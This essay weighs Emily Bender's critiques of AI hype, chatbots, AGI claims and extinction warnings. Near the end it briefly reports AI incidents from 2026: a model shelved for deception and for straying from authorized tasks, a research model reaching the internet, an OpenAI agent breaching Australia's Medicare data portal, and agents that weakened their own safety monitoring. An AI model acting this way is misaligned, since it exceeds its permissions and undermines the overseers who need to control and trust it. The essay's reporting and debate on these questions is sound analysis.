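These are not overall error rates, and chatbots that search the web don't rely on memory alone. But Bender's warning is justified for a product that makes up answers to more than half of the questions it can't answer. The figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile with the Magic 8 Ball comparison, since nobody could adjust that toy to withhold only its wrong answers.

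In *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), a talk to computing students, Bender argued that a chatbot is probably more dangerous when it is right 95 percent of the time than when it is right 70 percent of the time, because people stop checking. This is possible, but only if users catch most of the less accurate system's mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the better system gives 5 wrong ones and the worse system gives 30, so even if nobody checks the better system, users of the worse one would have to catch more than 25 mistakes to be safer. The argument is stronger when it takes the number of users into account, since many more people will rely on a system that is usually right.

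Bender also worries about people who never chose to use a chatbot, because synthetic text ends up on web pages that everyone reads. She compares this to an oil spill. An early example was Galactica, a model Meta released in November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts, and offered it as a tool for summarizing research and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write fluent articles on subjects such as the history of bears in space, with references to papers that did not exist. Meta took the public version down after three days. The fake references are the worst part, because references are where readers start when they want to check an article.

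Bender rejects "hallucination", the usual word for such inventions, for three reasons she gave in *Unsafe AI for Education*. Hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. The word also makes light of a symptom of serious mental illness. And it suggests that the system normally gets things right and occasionally slips, whereas she says it does the same thing every time, picking likely next words. Her first two reasons are sound. The third is true of the procedure but misses differences inside the model. Anthropic researchers reported in March 2025 that one of their models had internal features that responded to familiar names and switched off a default refusal to answer. Some inventions happened when those features responded to a name but the model had little other information stored about it.

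### Students and data workers

Bender has the same concern about responsibility in education. When her interviewers asked about using generated text as free teaching material, she called the idea "terrifying", because the point of open educational resources is that a teacher makes something, names the sources and stands behind it.

Experimental results on learning are more mixed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that they took without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and did no measurable harm to exam scores. These results support Bender's suspicion of chatbots that simply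 give answers, but count against a general rule that no student should use a chatbot.

Bender counts data work among the things that the 2021 paper missed. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labeling disturbing text, at least six times what Sama's Kenyan workers took home. In her 2025 slides, Bender lists this "ghost work" among the ways AI dehumanizes people, because the product looks automatic only as long as the workers stay out of sight. Her complaint about pay and conditions is strong, but a company could meet it by paying properly and providing psychological care, without giving up the technology.

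### When is synthetic text acceptable?

In *ChatGP-why*, Bender lists conditions for using text from a language model. Either only the form of the text matters, or somebody can check the content thoroughly and efficiently. The text's fluency must not mislead anyone, somebody must be able to catch bias and hateful content, and the task must not call for originality. The developer must also have used fair labor practices and no stolen data. Bender thought a few uses might meet these conditions, such as a practice partner for language learners, characters in video games, or help finding a word that one can describe but not recall. Even then, she asked whether they were worth the environmental and social harm.

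Two months later she applied the checklist to medicine and found "almost no appropriate use cases". A doctor can check a generated discharge summary, but may not have time. Doctors cannot check a translation into a language they do not speak, and patients cannot check a diagnosis. She approved of a chatbot that only helps patients search a database of vetted information. The checklist is sensible, but it omits any comparison with what patients would have otherwise. When a patient and doctor share no language and no interpreter is available, the alternative to a risky translation is no translation.

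Apart from its condition about labor and data, the list is also more permissive of some current uses than Bender is. People can often check software efficiently by running tests, and a proof checker can do the same for mathematics. But the labor and data condition excludes nearly every leading model, whatever its use. Whether the data is "stolen" is disputed. An American judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

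### Laws and refusal

Bender wants governments to begin with the laws they have. She often quotes American regulators' statement of April 2023 that existing law has no exception for AI, so a landlord who uses software to discriminate is still discriminating. She told the Kurdish magazine Gulan (2026) that regulators should think in terms of people's rights, mainly the rights to privacy, to environmental protection and to organize at work, and should protect the public's information from synthetic media. She would require companies to disclose their training data and to mark synthetic media so that others can detect it. She also wants people harmed by an automated decision to have a way to challenge it.

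She also favors banning some practices outright, so that regulators don't have to weigh each case, and she wants companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework that three American advocacy groups published in August 2023, makes both demands. The practices it would ban include emotion recognition and predictive policing.

Drug regulation also puts the burden of proof on the seller, and the approach is attractive in both cases because the company knows the most about its product. It is harder to apply to chatbots because, unlike drugs, they usually have no stated use. Bender considers that a fault of the product. She objects to "everything machines" because nobody can test a system for its intended use if it has none. Under her rule, companies would probably have to sell narrower tools, each for a purpose they could test.

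Where laws are lacking, Bender recommends refusal. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna encourage readers to question what a system automates and who profits, to make fun of inflated claims, and to decline to use the products. They also see a role for unions. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Bender's position has hardened over time. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) asked researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and discussed how to keep large models available for captioning, which helps deaf people. In an August 2026 post, Bender (2026) invited readers to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance.

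### Does the wording matter?

Bender's last remedy, which anybody can adopt, is to replace words that make software sound human. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), she and Nanna Inie, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, suggest calling speech recognition "automatic transcription", a chatbot a "conversation simulator", and hallucinations "undesirable output". They call an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they enjoy the acronym, PUSM. They also advise against writing that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task, since that implies feelings.

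Critics commonly argue that humanizing words lead people to trust software too much. Bender helped to test this in an experiment with 954 people, described in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two kinds of drone, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with humanizing language and one without. Each participant saw all eight pairs, with one randomly chosen product in each pair described in humanizing language and the other in plain language. Some participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give users better output, and some answered both questions.

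If wording made no difference, participants would choose the humanized descriptions about half the time. For personal trust, the count was 2,544 to 2,441, or 51 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = .14). For quality of output, it was 2,529 to 2,439, also 51 percent. With samples of this size, an average effect of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. Participants preferred the humanized versions of the recommendation systems and personal assistants, but they preferred the plain version of one legal adviser. Inie and colleagues ran so many comparisons that a few such results would turn up by chance.

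The experiment made participants pick one product even if they distrusted both, which many said they did, so it could not show whether humanizing words raise trust in AI products generally. The descriptions were also under 80 words, and their effect may differ from that of years of headlines or of a chatbot that says "I". But the experiment tested the kind of change that Bender and Inie recommend to writers, and it found no overall effect on which product people trusted.

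So clarity is the better reason for changing the words. "Automatic transcription" is clear because it describes what the software does, but "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is unclear because it includes a judgment that is wrong whenever somebody has checked the agent's work.

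## Why does Bender call "AI" and "AGI" marketing terms and reject warnings of human extinction?

Bender wants people to give up the word "AI" more than any other. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, call it a marketing term that "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies". They say companies use it when they can profit from persuading buyers that a product resembles a person. Companies don't sell calculators as AI, for example, even though calculators are much better than people at arithmetic.

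In her encyclopedia article, Bender traces this use back to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. He and his three co-authors needed one name for a mixed set of topics, from programming languages to neural networks, and wanted to set their work apart from the neighboring field of cybernetics. Bender thinks little has changed except who provides the money. In January 2026 she told National Geographic that companies saying "AI" mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", as Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports.

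A name chosen to please a funder can still come to mean something definite, so the term's history proves little. The argument depends on what the label covers now and how it affects people who hear it.

### One name for many systems

Bender and Hanna suggest asking what a system automates, and they distinguish five kinds of automation: making decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan; classifying things; recommending things; converting things from one format to another, as in transcription and translation; and generating text and images. Chatbots matter most to the argument because readers imagine a mind behind fluent text. Calling unrelated software "AI" as well, such as a program that scores applicants for benefits, makes it seem more intelligent too.

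This is plausible, but neither the book nor the article tests it, and several of the book's worst cases involve officials who trusted software before ChatGPT existed. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020, after face-matching software picked his driver's license photo out of 49 million photos. That August, an algorithm graded British students who could not sit their exams, based partly on how earlier pupils at their schools had done.

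Asking what a system automates is still good advice. It lets Bender and Hanna accept some machine learning, including spell-checkers and software that flags parts of a scan for radiologists to examine more closely. In her posts, Bender also approves of a transcription system that Māori people built for their own language, with a language model as one component.

Bender also argues that the label "AI" hides human labor. She cites an industry estimate that about 80 percent of the effort in building a machine-learning product goes into work on data. Amazon's "just walk out" shops, which seemed to have no cashiers, relied on workers in India. The label also helps people avoid responsibility. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions are purely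 mechanical, ordinary software can make them, and if they require judgment, elected officials are shirking their duty by delegating them. Her argument would hold even if Diella were very capable, because voters cannot remove a chatbot from office.

### What would show that a system is general?

Bender first objects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do, has no agreed definition. With no agreed definition to use, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft took the definition of intelligence in their GPT-4 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", from a 1994 public letter by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which also defended claims about racial differences in IQ. According to Live Science's *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, they quickly removed the citation and the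 definition when Bender and Hanna told them about the letter. Bender and Hanna also object more fundamentally to ranking people or machines by a single quantity of intelligence, because that idea has long been used to justify racism.

In a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that courts convict murderers without a perfect definition of murder, and that an idea's bad origins do not make it false. Both points are correct, but the lack of a definition matters when people make promises about AGI. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as a system able to earn $100 billion in profit, which strongly supports calling AGI a marketing term.

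Bender also argues that the tests in use could not measure generality, a case she made in 2021 with Deborah Raji and three others in "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark". The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After several rooms of assorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score systems, resemble the museum. ImageNet contains photographs sorted into categories and SuperGLUE contains eight language tasks, but researchers treated success on them as progress toward general vision or general understanding.

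The objection has a statistical form. If testers draw *n* tasks at random from a known population and a system succeeds on a share *p* of them, then *p* estimates its success rate on the whole population, with a standard error of

`√(p(1 − p) / n)`

Nobody can sample randomly from everything people can do, because no list of those things exists. The formula therefore gives no information about generality, however large *n* is. The paper recommends testing systems on specific, well-defined tasks instead.

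The 155 pages of "Sparks" mostly describe how an early version of GPT-4 handled problems the researchers chose themselves, such as writing code that draws a unicorn. They did not use a fixed benchmark, and they admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender called the paper junk science, partly because of the secrecy around such research. "Junk" is harsh given that admission, but outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same model, and the title overstated the evidence.

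### The record in 2026

Bender's encyclopedia article says that systems for protein folding, chess, translation and conversation are separate and "all purpose-built". This is true of the leading protein-folding program, but the same chatbots now handle translation, conversation, programming and office work. Because developers train one model for all of these tasks, it can be called "general-purpose" in a plain sense, without relying on a theory of intelligence.

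The Remote Labor Index comes closer than "Sparks" to the kind of test that Bender and Raji asked for. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. With the index's 240 projects, chance would move such a score by only about six points either way. The results show rapid improvement across many kinds of paid work, which is what most people want to know about when they ask about AGI. They do not show that a system can do everything, because Fable still failed on most of the projects and the index covers only work done on a computer.

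The mathematical results do not depend on a benchmark. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. All of these proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described both results on his blog.

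Bender's general answer to such evidence, given in a series of posts, is that people are "wishcasting" when they point to scientific results from outside their own fields, usually relying on media coverage. She advises them to stop lumping the systems behind those results together with the rest of "AI". This is a reasonable warning to an executive who cites a protein-folding program to sell a chatbot, but it does not apply to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years and said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

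*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, as Eye magazine notes in its review, and some of its examples of hype have aged badly. In the excerpt *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, Bender and Hanna list the promise that AI will soon do science for us, and say that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner". By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, although California had just barred them from freeways. Bender also objects to "citations to the future", in which sellers excuse a product's faults by pointing to what later versions will do. Buyers should judge a product by what it does today, but a critic trying to predict how the technology will affect society has to consider later versions too.

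Samuel Bowman, then a computer scientist at New York University, warned of this in a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He found that researchers kept citing the failures of outdated models as if current ones shared them. In a 2017 experiment, for example, adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage had misled software that answered questions about it. Later models did much better, but papers still cited the old result. Bowman argued that such understatement damages critics' credibility and leaves people unprepared for the harm capable systems can do.

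Bender responds to Bowman in a footnote to her encyclopedia article, though to a 2023 podcast interview rather than this paper. She finds it suspect when promoters of language models call their systems' capabilities mysterious. Such claims extrapolate from finite benchmarks, she writes, and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. She suggests that the model may only be predicting words and that testers may be mistaking this for reasoning. Her standard is too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. And the testers' mistake does not arise when Lean checks a proof, since Lean only checks whether each step follows from the ones before.

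### Why Bender treats doom as hype

*The AI Con* opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this talk "a ruse" that keeps the public in awe of the technology and too distracted to notice what companies are doing with it. A range that wide suggests the guests had no shared method, but it is no reason to prefer the lowest number.

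Bender says that warning people about a product's terrible power is another way to advertise that power. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she says "doomers" and "boosters" both believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill us or solve our problems. The netwars review of *The AI Con* (2025) praises the book for avoiding both positions. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) calls it "an exceptionally strong polemic", but says some readers may find its tone dismissive and snarky.

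She had made a similar argument in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Bender and her three co-authors replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" come from the people and companies that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, answered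 that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention.

The letter is an awkward example of the two-sided coin, because people do not campaign to halt something they consider inevitable. But the objection that it shifted blame from companies to imagined "digital minds" is fair, since the law can fine only the companies.

Journalists soon began writing about a schism between AI ethics and AI safety. In a July 2023 essay, Bender called this picture ahistorical, because a schism divides something that was once whole. On her account, scholars of present harms had built up years of research, which people worried about all-powerful machines mostly ignored. The two communities did develop with different methods and institutions. Aaronson, who began working on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same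 thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström (2024) recounts.

Bender explains the fear of extinction partly through ideology. She draws on Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2024 traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements they call by the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the roots of these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Bender says the movements' followers consider present suffering immaterial compared with the vast numbers of simulated people who might exist one day.

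This may help explain why rich donors pay for some kinds of research and not others, but it does not show that the warnings are false, and many people who give them hold none of these views. The summary also misdescribes effective altruists, who have given a great deal of money to prevent malaria. Bender and Hanna make a better argument in the book's sixth chapter, where they ask why people who worry about humanity's future are not doing all they can to cut carbon emissions. Someone who thinks AI is the greater danger can answer that question, but it is harder to answer for a company that warns of catastrophe while building ever larger data centers.

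Geoffrey Hinton is hard to fit into this account. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, and in May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the danger. He also said Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, which helps explain why her allies took offense. In May 2026, on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna played a clip of a speaker appealing to scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bender objected that many of them no longer do science, that plenty of other scientists disagree, and that the speaker had treated a frightening possibility as something already happening. The last objection is the strongest. But Bender herself wants companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, and under that rule a serious possibility of catastrophe would be enough to put the burden of proof on the company.

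### Does fear sell?

Bender repeated the marketing explanation to the BBC in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies tell people to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

Companies may well gain from seeming powerful, but a warning can be true whatever the speaker's motive, and some people who give such warnings have given up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings kills everybody, left OpenAI in 2024, a year before he published it, because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Hanna mistakenly told KQED that the scenario's lead author works at OpenAI.

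The events of 2026 are a better test, because some of them were setbacks for the companies. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither step caused a long delay, since a successor came out in November, and a company can get good publicity from looking careful. But a company can say its models are too powerful without holding back a product, and this model's faults would hardly appeal to business customers.

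Marketing is an even worse explanation for an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age, and a company that wanted to use it as advertising would not have kept it secret for three months.

Such incidents also bear on whether a system must understand anything to be dangerous. Bender and Hanna describe the feared scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have interests of their own. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who warn of extinction have often said that consciousness is beside the point. They fear software that competently pursues a badly specified goal. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Even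 if those agents understood as little as Bender and Koller's octopus, the effect on the monitoring was the same. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and incidents on this scale don't show that extinction is likely. They do show that companies already run software they don't fully control, and Bender's insistence on holding the builders responsible suits such cases well.

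Bender claims that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in 2025, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't rule out that such talk distracts legislators and donors, who have limited time and money.

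### An objection from the left

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer share most of Bender's politics and admire much of this work, but they think "hype" is the wrong target. Calling something hype means saying it does not work as advertised. They point to the American government's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. The software surely flags some of the wrong people, but those mistakes help if the aim is to frighten everyone into silence.

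They make a similar argument about wages. An employer can make the threat of replacement believable with software that is cheap and just good enough, even if it is not as good as the staff, in the way that fast fashion took over much of the clothing market without matching a tailor's work. Claims that advertise the software to investors therefore also sound like threats to workers.

Bender's 2026 article partly answers this objection. It calls AI a parlor trick, but also an ideology and a means of centralizing power, and it describes how translators lost work and were then offered lower pay to correct a machine's output. The objection still applies to *The AI Con*, whose stated goal is to prevent harm by teaching people to spot hype. It has also become stronger as the technology has improved, because an agent that can complete 41 percent of freelance projects is a much more believable threat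 to a freelancer than one that can complete 2.5 percent.
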